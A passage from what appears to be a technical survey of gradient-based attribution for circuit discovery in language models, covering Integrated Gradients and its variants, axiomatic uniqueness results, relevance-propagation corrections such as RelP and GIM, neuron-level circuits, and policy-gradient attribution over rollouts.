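| Effect of ablating one unit | 0 | 1 |
| Size of a minimal subset | 1 | 2 |

A minimal subset for OR is either unit alone, while for AND it is both units. The IG scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to decide whether to keep one unit or two. I×G and ablation distinguish the functions, but for OR they suggest that neither unit matters, the same problem Wang and colleagues had with backup name movers. The I×G and ablation scores also total 0 for OR and 2 for AND, so they don't add up to the true change in output, which is 1 in both cases.

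The gradients along the path distinguish OR from AND, but IG loses this information by averaging them. At the baseline, the gradient is 1 for OR and 0 for AND, and these values are reversed at the actual input. Looking at the two ends of the path separately can show that one unit is enough for OR and that both are needed for AND.

This can make an IG ranking include redundant units in a circuit. Suppose a third unit, c, contributes 0.4 to the output by itself. The IG scores are then 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.4 for c, whether a and b are combined by OR or by AND. Keeping the top two units, a and b, gives an output of 1.0 in both cases. That is the best two units can do with AND, but with OR, a and c would give the full 1.4, because b adds nothing once a is kept.

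IG can also give a score of 0 to a unit that is necessary for the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the path, IG gives x₁ the whole score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Yet setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so a circuit with only the units that have non-zero IG scores would fail completely in this case.

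The formula a + b − ab is a more convenient model of OR than the maximum of a and b. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that IG is undefined for the maximum on this path. The two inputs are equal at every point on the path, and the maximum has a corner, and so no gradient, wherever its inputs are equal.

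### From inputs to internal units

Sundararajan and colleagues defined integrated gradients for a network's inputs, which can move in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. An internal unit's value depends on the inputs and may jump, stall or go backwards as they move steadily along that line. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways.

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed in 2018, follows the unit wherever it goes. For a unit with value y, it is

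conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

Lundstrom and colleagues derive a unit's score by adding up the part of each input's IG score that flows through the unit. To approximate it, a program multiplies the unit's gradient at each point on the path by the change in the unit's value since the previous point, then adds up the products. This needs only the unit's value and gradient at each point, while the original formula also seemed to require the gradient of every unit with respect to every input, which would take far more memory.

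A common variant puts the change in activation outside the sum. It takes the unit's total change from baseline to actual input and multiplies it by the plain average of the gradients:

variant = (y(x) − y(x′)) · (1/m) · Σ ∂F/∂y, over the same m points

Conductance and the variant are equal if y changes at a steady rate, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose a network has one input x, one unit y = x² and the output F = y², and x goes from 0 to 1. The output changes by 1, and conductance gives the unit a score of 1. The variant averages the gradient 2y = 2x² evenly over x, which gives two thirds because it puts too much weight on the start of the path, where the unit has hardly changed.

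Arora and colleagues call the variant technically incorrect but observe that the two methods seem to agree strongly on tasks in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. This is probably because the activations of transformer language models change at a fairly steady rate as the input embeddings move. If so, the choice between the methods should rarely change a ranking much, at least for attention heads and MLP blocks.

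Conductance satisfies completeness for the units in a layer if all the information has to pass through that layer, meaning that their scores add up to the change in output. In a chain of two such layers, each layer's scores add up to the full change, so the total over the whole network counts it twice. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every head and MLP block, so the scores of all the heads in one layer need not add up to the change.

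Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance by deleting units from ResNet-152, an image classifier with 1,000 categories. In an early convolutional layer, zeroing the highest-scoring units first quickly destroyed the model's accuracy, while zeroing the lowest-scoring first preserved it better than a random order did. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. The researchers' explanation was that importance is spread evenly over that layer's neurons, in which case any ranking would make little difference.

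Another approach is to interpolate the activations instead of the inputs. The network runs on the clean input while the unit's value moves in a straight line from its corrupted value to its clean one. In the example with y = x², this gives the correct score of 1. If only one unit moves at a time, the result is exactly the effect of ablating it, as Ancona and colleagues' argument shows, so the estimate has no advantage over ablating the unit directly. Moving many units together saves computation but brings back the ambiguity between OR and AND. Hanna and colleagues found that a method of this kind performed about as well as EAP-IG but was slower, because the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

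EAP-IG itself interpolates the input embeddings and uses the form with the change outside the sum. The score of an edge from u to v is

(z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) · Σ ∂M/∂(input of v), over m blends of the corrupted and clean inputs

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs and M is the metric, such as a logit difference. Since most of the gradients come from blended inputs, on which the prediction differs from the original one, EAP-IG can also use KL divergence.

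### Expected gradients and the cost of each method

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, while Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG works with only five. Each calculation takes a forward and a backward pass, so even with five, IG in theory takes about five times as long as I×G.

Expected gradients (Erion et al., 2021) needs one backward pass per example. It picks a random point on the path and uses the gradient there instead of the average. The original method also draws its baselines at random from the data, but Arora and colleagues adapted it to use each example's corrupted input as the baseline. The score for a single example is noisy. For the OR function, it could be anything from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The average over 500 such examples would have a standard error of about 0.013 around the IG value of 0.5.

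This works well for circuit research, where researchers usually want one ranking for a whole task and would average over many sentence pairs anyway. It works less well for explaining a single answer, because that would require sampling many points on one path, which would eliminate the saving.

| Method | Where it measures the gradient | Backward passes per example |
|---|---|---|
| I×G, including EAP | clean input | 1 |
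| IG on inputs, conductance and the common variant | m points between the two inputs | m (5, 10 or 30 for the IG versions that Arora and colleagues tested) |
| EAP-IG | m blended inputs | m (5 for Hanna and colleagues) |
| Interpolated activations | m blends of each layer's activations | grows with m and the number of layers |
| Expected gradients | one random point on the path | 1 |

Unlike the cost of ablation, none of these costs depends on the number of units.

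### The axiomatic case and the dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG mainly from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have. They had looked for an experiment that would show which method was best, but no test they considered could separate flaws in the attribution method from flaws in the model or the strange effects of altering its inputs.

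One of their axioms, sensitivity, requires that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. I×G fails this in the ReLU example. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which replace ordinary gradients with their own rules, violate it. IG satisfies both axioms, along with completeness. It also satisfies the dummy axiom, which requires a score of 0 for any input that the function does not depend on. IG is also linear, so the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.

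Integrating the gradient along any path from the baseline to the input, straight or not, gives a method that shares these properties. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that such path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They also claimed that IG is the only path method that always preserves symmetry, meaning it gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role and have the same values.

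They acknowledged one exception, the Shapley value from game theory, if a method may average over several paths. It is computed by switching the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output, and averaging over every possible order. It satisfies the same axioms, but n inputs have n! orders, far too many to try for a large network.

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated. Sundararajan and colleagues had taken the proof from research on sharing the costs of a project, where higher demand never reduces the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. But a neural network's output can fall as an input increases, so attribution methods must be allowed to give negative scores. Allowing them admits methods that the original theorem excluded.

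The excluded methods use paths that double back. For the AND function from earlier, one such path visits (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in that order. The gradient with respect to a is b, so a gets credit only when it moves while b is 1. This happens once, when a falls from 1 to 0, so a scores −1. Unit b rises twice while a is 1, so it scores 2. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But a's negative score is absurd, because raising a never lowers the output.

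Lundstrom and colleagues therefore added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no score may be negative if moving inputs from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose paths never move an input back towards its baseline value. They also extended the result to ReLU networks under some technical conditions.

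That still leaves many methods besides IG. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that symmetry doesn't single out the straight path, since other paths that satisfy all of the original axioms are easy to construct. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later gave several sets of axioms that only IG satisfies. One set applies to methods that use a single path that never doubles back. Among these, only IG preserves symmetry and is unaffected by changes of scale, such as measuring an input in feet instead of metres.

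The uniqueness claim therefore holds in a corrected form. It is probably not a good reason to choose Integrated Gradients when looking for small circuits, because none of the axioms is about which units are sufficient. Completeness and symmetry even prevent a method from distinguishing OR from AND. In each function the two units play the same role and the total change is 1, so any method that satisfies both axioms, including the Shapley value, must give each unit 0.5.

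Symmetry also causes a problem in the example with the third unit, c. When OR combines a and b, the best one-unit circuit is either a or b, and the best two-unit circuit adds c. A ranking that is right at both sizes must put c between a and b, which is impossible if a and b have equal scores. Equal scores make sense for explaining a prediction fairly, but arbitrarily favouring one of the duplicates would be better for finding a small sufficient set.

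### Questions that complete scores cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a more general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider people who use attribution scores to predict what a model would do if one input changed. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would raise the chance of approval. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

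Suppose a user sees only the scores and uses some rule to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to a feature near its current value, such as that it rises or that it falls. The rule has one worst-case rate of correct answers when the first hypothesis is true and another when the second is true. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the scores provide no guaranteed improvement on guessing.

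An Integrated Gradients score records the total change in the output since the baseline, so it doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling at the actual input. For one feature with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). The function f(x) = x has a score of 1 and is rising at x = 1. Another function could start at 0, climb to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then fall to 1 at x = 1. Its score is also 1, but it is falling at x = 1. In general, a model can behave in any way near the actual input and still have the same score, because changes elsewhere on the way from the baseline can make up the difference.

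The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also requires a class of models rich enough to contain functions with any local behaviour of interest that are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition for piecewise linear behaviour. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

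The theorem covers the worst case over all models in a class, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran tests on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they used each method to predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did clearly better than chance on images.

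The plain gradient reliably measures sensitivity to small enough changes. The theorem doesn't apply to gradients, because they aren't complete, or to learned masks whose scores are neither complete nor linear. It also doesn't rule out testing sensitivity by running the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test sensitivity to ten features with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the model's output can't change faster than its inputs.

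Circuit researchers mostly want to know what happens when a unit is set to its baseline value. The theorem doesn't cover that question, because the range of changes then includes the baseline. With a single unit, completeness makes the IG score equal to the effect of ablation. With two or more units, the score and the effect can differ, as in the OR and AND examples, so the scores still need checking. Measuring a circuit's faithfulness is the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

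### Does the extra computation pay?

On verb agreement, the circuit was faithful with gradient averaging and useless without it. Averaging helped much less in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026), which scored the written steps of a model's reasoning instead of its internal units. Reasoning models solve a mathematics problem by writing out a long chain of steps, many of them unnecessary, and the researchers looked for the smallest set of steps that still led to the right answer.

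The method scored each step by its influence on later ones and discarded those with too little influence on the answer. It then tried deleting the remaining steps, starting with the lowest-scoring. It kept a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and could plausibly have written the shortened chain. The steps left at the end formed the core subset.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the researchers compared three measures of influence: the size of the plain gradient, gradient times input, and IG with five steps. IG gave marginally smaller core subsets but took substantially more computation, so they used plain gradients for the rest of their work. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the core subset averaged 27.8% of the steps with plain gradients, 29.2% with gradient times input and 26.1% with IG.

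A better ranking can make little difference in this test. Deleting steps in random order gave an average of 30.0% for the same model, only 3.9 percentage points more than IG. The procedure runs the model to check every deletion, so it usually keeps a vital step even if that step has a low score. Reading a circuit directly from a ranking omits this check, so a vital step with a low score is left out, which is how EAP failed on verb agreement.

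## Corrected gradients and how few neurons they need

Integrated Gradients handles a misleading gradient by averaging it over many points. RelP, AttnLRP and GIM instead change how the backward pass treats the operations in a transformer that make the gradient misleading, and leave the forward pass unchanged. They need only one backward pass. RelP has found circuits of about 200 neurons for verb agreement in a model with eight billion parameters.

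### Where ordinary gradients go wrong

One of these operations is the softmax inside every attention head. A head computes an attention score (unrelated to attribution scores) for each position it can read from. The score measures how well the current position's "query" matches that position's "key". The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the "values" at those positions.

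Suppose a head reads from two positions with attention scores of 5 and 0 and scalar values of 1 and 0. The attention weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so the output is 0.993. If the corrupted input lowers the first score to −5, the output falls by 0.987. I×G predicts a fall of 0.066, because a weight so close to 1 barely changes when its attention score changes slightly. This softmax saturation is an example of the local flatness that Kramár and colleagues blamed for missed units. Patching the attention score directly would show its full effect.

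Patching also fails when two positions hold the same information. Take three positions with attention scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Lowering one of the 5s to −5 reduces the output by only 0.003, because the softmax shifts the lost weight to the other position with the same value. Lowering both to −5 reduces it by 0.983. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, which introduced GIM, calls this attention self-repair. It is the same problem as with the OR function, but within a single head, and it hides the importance of any earlier unit that acts by changing the queries and keys.

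The gradient of the output z with respect to the attention score at position j shows why:

∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ s_k (g_j − g_k), summed over the other positions k

Here s_j is the attention weight at position j, and g_j is how fast z rises with that weight. If every position with a substantial weight has the same g, the differences between those g values are zero, and the remaining terms are tiny because their weights are. In the three-position example the gradient is 0.0017, so I×G predicts a fall of 0.017 for a change of 10.

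The same paper looked for self-repair in real models. It took the top 1% of attention weights by influence and kept the cases in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. Every input contained such cases, on average 65 to 1,200 of them, depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on arbitrary thresholds, but in the selected cases, ablating the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone.

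Layer normalisation hides effects in a similar way. Before each attention or MLP block, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing one contribution usually shrinks the divisor, which amplifies the others and partly makes up for the loss. With a baseline of zero, the I×G scores of everything in the stream must add up to about 0, even if the stream determines the answer, because doubling the whole stream leaves the normalised version essentially unchanged.

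Products cause the opposite problem. In the gated MLP blocks of most recent models, each neuron's value is a product of two numbers computed from the same input. The GIM paper gives an example from attention, where an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, and their product is 180. Setting the input to 0 would reduce the product by 180, but I×G predicts 360 because it counts the input's whole effect once through the query and again through the key. This doubling would repeat at each gated MLP block, so a path through three of them would get eight times the credit it should.

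### The corrections, rule by rule

All three methods build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique from 2015 that divides a model's output among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among its inputs, and so on backwards. LRP's main principle is conservation, which means that the contributions in every layer should add up to the logit being explained (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). Researchers can implement LRP as I×G with altered derivatives for a few operations. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), for example, uses AttnLRP in this form so that it needs only one backward pass.

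| Operation | RelP | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | treat the divisor as constant | treat the divisor as constant | treat the divisor as constant |
| Activation function x·σ(x) | treat σ(x) as constant | treat σ(x) as constant | ordinary gradient |
| Attention weights | treat as constant | ordinary softmax gradient | gradient of a softer softmax |
| Product of two computed values | halve the gradient | halve the gradient | halve the gradient |

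*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, or RelP, which is I×G with the corrected gradient in place of the ordinary one. Treating the divisors, activation gates and attention weights as constants makes most of the network linear, and I×G is exact for linear functions. The products in gated MLP blocks remain nonlinear, and halving their gradients corrects for this. Arora and colleagues prove that for a zero baseline the resulting scores have the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, without averaging.

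Halving agrees with Integrated Gradients on the AND function, where it turns I×G's scores of 1 and 1 into 0.5 and 0.5. But it is exact only when the baseline is zero. If two factors both fall from 1 to 0.9, their product falls by 0.19. The ordinary gradient predicts 0.20, while the halved one predicts 0.10. Halving can therefore make the estimate worse when the clean and corrupted inputs produce similar values. The GIM paper also objects that one unit's output may affect the query much more than the key, which would make dividing by 2 too crude.

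The drawback of freezing the attention weights is that RelP gives no credit to a unit that only influences where later heads attend. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets credit flow through the softmax to the queries and keys. But it uses the ordinary gradient for the softmax, so it is still vulnerable to saturation and self-repair.

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) addresses this by halving the attention scores and recomputing the softmax in the backward pass, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 2. This flattens the weights, so positions with different values get enough weight to keep the gradient from vanishing. With the softened weights, the formula above gives an estimate of 0.70 in the two-position example, up from 0.066 and much closer to the true 0.987. In the three-position example, the estimate for each of the two large attention scores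 rises from 0.017 to 0.19. That overstates the effect of replacing one of them (0.003) but is closer than the original estimate to the effect of replacing both (0.983).

Whether this is an improvement depends on the task. The GIM paper acknowledges that it assumes any change will affect all the interacting attention scores together. This assumption suits circuit evaluation, where the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit at once. It is less suitable for finding the smallest circuit, because it raises the attribution scores of both duplicates when the circuit needs only one.

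### How much the corrections help

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. They compared its scores with the true effects of activation patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, but the gains for attention outputs were smaller.

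A high correlation here means that RelP predicts the effect of patching one unit at a time, so it can miss redundant units, as that test does. A few large effects can also dominate a correlation. Still, the contrast between MLP blocks and attention fits a result from the Matryoshka Attribution paper, in which Arora and colleagues compared how several methods rank attention heads and MLP blocks. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with the stronger ones about the MLP blocks but broadly agreed with them about the heads.

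The GIM paper's broadest test was on input words instead of internal units, and covered seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with one to nine billion parameters. The six datasets covered yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), fact checking (FEVER and SciFact), the sentiment of tweets and film reviews, and hate speech detection (HateXplain). One measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's prediction falls when the highest-scoring words are removed, so higher is better. The other, sufficiency, is how far it falls when only those words remain, so lower is better.

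GIM beat I×G and Integrated Gradients (IG) in nearly all cases, but its lead over AttnLRP was much smaller. AttnLRP had no implementation for Gemma, so the two methods can be compared on five models, with six datasets and two measures each, for a total of 60 results. GIM was better in 38, AttnLRP was better in 14, and they tied to two decimal places in 8. For example, on BoolQ with Llama 3.1 8B, comprehensiveness was 0.39 for I×G, 0.40 for IG, 0.61 for AttnLRP and 0.60 for GIM.

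Most of GIM's improvement came from its two older rules, halving and the frozen normalisation. When the rules were removed one at a time, comprehensiveness fell by an average of 0.30 without halving, 0.12 without the frozen normalisation and 0.01 without the softer softmax, across the experiment's five models and six datasets. Sufficiency worsened by 0.31, 0.27 and 0.03 respectively. So although self-repair is common, correcting for it with the softer softmax made little difference to these scores. The softer softmax might help circuit search more, but we can't tell from this experiment. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GIM with all three rules had a higher average CPR than EAP-IG.

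### Neurons before and after the output projection

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also looked for verb-agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps, and somewhat more faithful for neurons. The size of a circuit depends heavily on what counts as a unit. About 100 sparse-autoencoder features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Results like these made neurons look like a poor basis for finding small circuits.

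Earlier comparisons had treated the outputs of an MLP block as its neurons. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that this had put neurons at a disadvantage. An MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B expands the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream into 14,336 neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and uses an output projection to mix the neurons back into 4,096 outputs.

The nonlinear function and the gating act on each neuron separately, which favors distinct roles for individual neurons during training. The same isn't true of the numbers after the projection, because each is a mixture of all the neurons. Preserving a single neuron's contribution could require keeping thousands of these numbers.

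Arora and colleagues tested both options on four kinds of sentence. In two of them, the model has to continue a phrase such as "The parents" with "are" instead of "is", or "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". The other two put the verb inside or after a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which calls for "does". Each corrupted input switches the subject between singular and plural. For each kind, the researchers ranked the units on 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others, replacing everything outside the circuit with its mean value. They measured the faithfulness of the circuit and also that of the model without the circuit, which should be close to 0.

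The first comparison used Integrated Gradients with ten steps for both bases. At similar faithfulness, circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, even though a block has 3.5 times as many neurons as outputs. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features.

The researchers then kept the neurons and replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. With about 200 neurons, the circuit's faithfulness was close to 1 and the remaining network's was close to 0. This closed the gap between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. The paper's abstract rounds the circuit's size to about 10², so "about 100 neurons" is best read as an order of magnitude.

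Most of the reduction therefore came from changing the basis. Changing the method also helped, but by much less than a factor of 100. RelP made circuits of MLP outputs and of the residual stream more faithful, slightly improved circuits of features from MLP outputs, and did not improve circuits of features from the residual stream.

The advantage of true neurons does not seem to depend on the details of the test. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, and the circuits in the two-billion-parameter model were again about 100 times smaller. In Llama, it persisted when the researchers ranked units using a zero baseline instead of corrupted inputs, and when they ablated with zeros instead of means.

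A circuit of 200 neurons is less than 0.01% of the units available for a six-token sentence. There are about 2.75 million of these units because the researchers counted a neuron separately at each token position. The units include only MLP neurons, so 200 is not the size of a complete mechanism for verb agreement. The attention heads are not part of the basis, so they keep running and can carry information between positions freely.

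The connections between the neurons are much less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons and scored up to 500,000 edges between them per sentence. The best version of RelP passed 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. It counted only the direct effect of one neuron on another by blocking gradients through the MLP blocks in between. It beat both Integrated Gradients and RelP without the blocking.

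Neuron circuits also had recognisable parts on a two-step recall task. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening, weakening or reversing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron usually changed the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter, although the researchers chose the 23 by hand.

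### A check against known neurons

Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that carry out addition. The model also uses some of these neurons for questions about hours, months and weekdays. They found the neurons by learning which directions in the layer's activity encode the answer and selecting the neurons that write most strongly to those directions.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used these neurons to test an uncorrected gradient score. The score multiplies a neuron's activity by the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction and takes the absolute value. For each task, they averaged the scores over 256 prompts and looked at the top 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons.

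| Task | Known neurons in the top 40 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 20 of 26 | 76.9% |
| Months | 13 of 16 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 | 93.3% |

A random choice of 40 neurons would on average contain fewer than 0.1 of the 28 addition neurons, so even the lowest figure is far above chance. But the score missed 11 of the 28, although a selection of 40 had room for all of them. The list of 28 may also be incomplete, since the method that found them could have missed others that matter. And because the test covers only one layer, it can't show whether the score compares neurons in different layers correctly, which is where errors from normalisation and repeated products should matter most.

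Shilov and colleagues also compared how useful eight scores were for finding "communities", groups of up to 128 neurons that repeatedly score highly together. A community explained a prompt if, within at least one layer, removing it substantially changed the prediction and ablating almost all the other neurons preserved it. On about 850,000 prompts, communities from the score above explained 9.94%, and communities from the gradient alone explained 6.31%. Three scores based on activity without gradients explained 2.5 to 2.7%, slightly less than the 2.91% for communities with shuffled members. The comparison did not include RelP, AttnLRP or GIM, so it supports using gradients but not any particular correction.

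The communities can be very small. One makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel, and its core is six neurons in six layers. The researchers kept only these six of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, plus four others that rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. The prediction barely changed (a median KL divergence of 0.05, compared with 4.99 when they removed the six).

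Even six neurons were more than the model needed. On 100 prompts where the community worked, removing any one member made almost no difference, and two of the six preserved the prediction nearly as well as all of them. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore have made all six look unimportant. The gradient score found them but did not show that two would be enough.

Verb agreement may be an unusually favourable case for small neuron circuits. The full study used ten million prompts to find communities, which explained at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts. Some of the other behaviours may depend on small groups that the search missed, for instance because it covered only the last position of each prompt. Others may be spread over so many neurons that no ranking could produce a small circuit in this basis.

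## Policy gradients as attribution scores

The gradient methods covered so far explain a number from a single forward pass, such as a logit difference. A model that reasons in writing may take thousands of passes to solve a problem. In each pass, it samples a token from its predicted probabilities and adds it to the text. At the end, a checker compares the model's answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call a complete run a rollout.

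Neither token sampling nor the reward has a useful gradient. After a slight change to one unit, the model usually samples the same token, so the slope is 0. Occasionally it samples a different token, and the text changes abruptly. Similarly, if the right answer is 42, then 40 and 41 both get a reward of 0, even though 41 is closer.

A researcher can avoid this problem by freezing the text of one rollout and differentiating the log probability of its answer. The gradient shows which units support the answer given the written reasoning. It can miss a unit that contributed by starting the right line of reasoning, because the frozen text already includes that start.

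Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, has the same obstacle, and the standard solution is the policy gradient. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, which for a language model is its token probabilities. A policy gradient estimates how the average reward over many rollouts would change if the policy changed slightly. That average varies smoothly with the policy, even though the reward from a single rollout does not.

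### The score-function identity

Let h be a unit's value, τ a rollout, π(τ; h) the probability that the model writes τ, and R(τ) the reward. The expected reward is

J(h) = Σ π(τ; h) · R(τ), summed over every text τ the model could write

The mark for a given text does not depend on h, so differentiating changes only the probabilities:

∂J/∂h = Σ R(τ) · ∂π(τ; h)/∂h

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different texts of just ten tokens. Sampling can't estimate it in this form either, because the terms are not weighted by how often the model writes each text. The chain rule supplies the missing weights. The derivative of log π is ∂π/∂h divided by π, so ∂π/∂h equals π times the derivative of log π. Substituting this gives

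∂J/∂h = Σ π(τ; h) · R(τ) · ∂log π(τ; h)/∂h = E[R(τ) · ∂log π(τ; h)/∂h]

where E is the average over rollouts. The probability of a rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over steps:

∂J/∂h = E[R(τ) · Σ ∂log π(a_t | s_t; h)/∂h], summed over steps t

Here a_t is the token drawn at step t and s_t is the text before it. A program can now sample rollouts, collect their marks, backpropagate the log probabilities of the tokens, and average the results. It doesn't need to differentiate the draw or the mark.

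This is the score-function identity, where "score" is the statistical term for the gradient of a log probability, not an attribution score. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) traces its use in machine learning to REINFORCE, Williams's 1992 algorithm. The estimate is right on average under mild conditions and works for discrete choices such as tokens, but it can have high variance (*Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, 2026). *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys the alternatives, including the pathwise estimator, which differentiates through the sampled value itself. Discrete tokens do not directly allow this.

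The derivation of the policy gradient doesn't require the quantity that varies to be a weight, as it is in training. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives a general method for estimating gradients in computations that mix fixed and random steps. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) applies it to any input that someone sets from outside, which includes a unit's value when a researcher overwrites it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, write out the proof for activations and use it in an attribution method called Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG). Khadka's pruning program also learned from rewards, but it trained a separate policy to choose what to ablate.

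### A one-token example

Suppose a model writes a single token and has two to choose from. The rewarded token has a logit of 2a + b, where a and b are two units, and the other token has a logit of 0. The expected reward is then the probability of the rewarded token:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(2a + b))

As a and b both go from 0 to 1, p rises from 0.5 to 0.953. Its slope is 2p(1 − p) with respect to a and p(1 − p) with respect to b.

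| | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients of expected reward | 0.302 | 0.151 | 0.453 |
| Gradient at the endpoint | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.136 |

The IG scores add up to the true rise in expected reward. The endpoint gradient scores add up to less than a third of it, because a model that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve. Both methods rank *a* above *b* here, but the difference in the size of the scores matters when a researcher adds them up over many prompts, since the endpoint gradient gives little weight to any prompt on which the model is reliably right.

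Estimates of these slopes from samples are noisy. At the start of the path, p is 0.5. If the model draws the rewarded token, the estimate for a is the reward of 1 times the slope of log p, which is 2(1 − p) = 1. If it draws the other token, the reward and the estimate are both 0. The estimate's mean is 0.5, which equals the true slope, and its standard deviation is also 0.5.

Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard error to 0.05, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Halving that error takes 400 samples. Either sample size is enough to show that unit a matters, but not to rank it against a unit with a true slope of 0.49. If the errors for the two units were independent, making the gap between their slopes twice its standard error would take about 20,000 samples.

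Errors are often correlated, which can help. In this example, every sample's estimate for b is half its estimate for a, so the ranking is right as soon as one rewarded token is sampled.

Long rollouts are much noisier because the formula adds a term for every token, including the many tokens that did not affect the answer. Suppose each of 2,000 tokens contributes an uncorrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total then has a standard deviation of about 22, and getting the standard error down to 0.05 takes 200,000 rollouts.

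### Advantages and groups

The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for that prompt. This baseline is not the same as the baseline input in IG. The reward minus this baseline is the advantage, which is positive for rollouts that did better than expected and negative for those that did worse.

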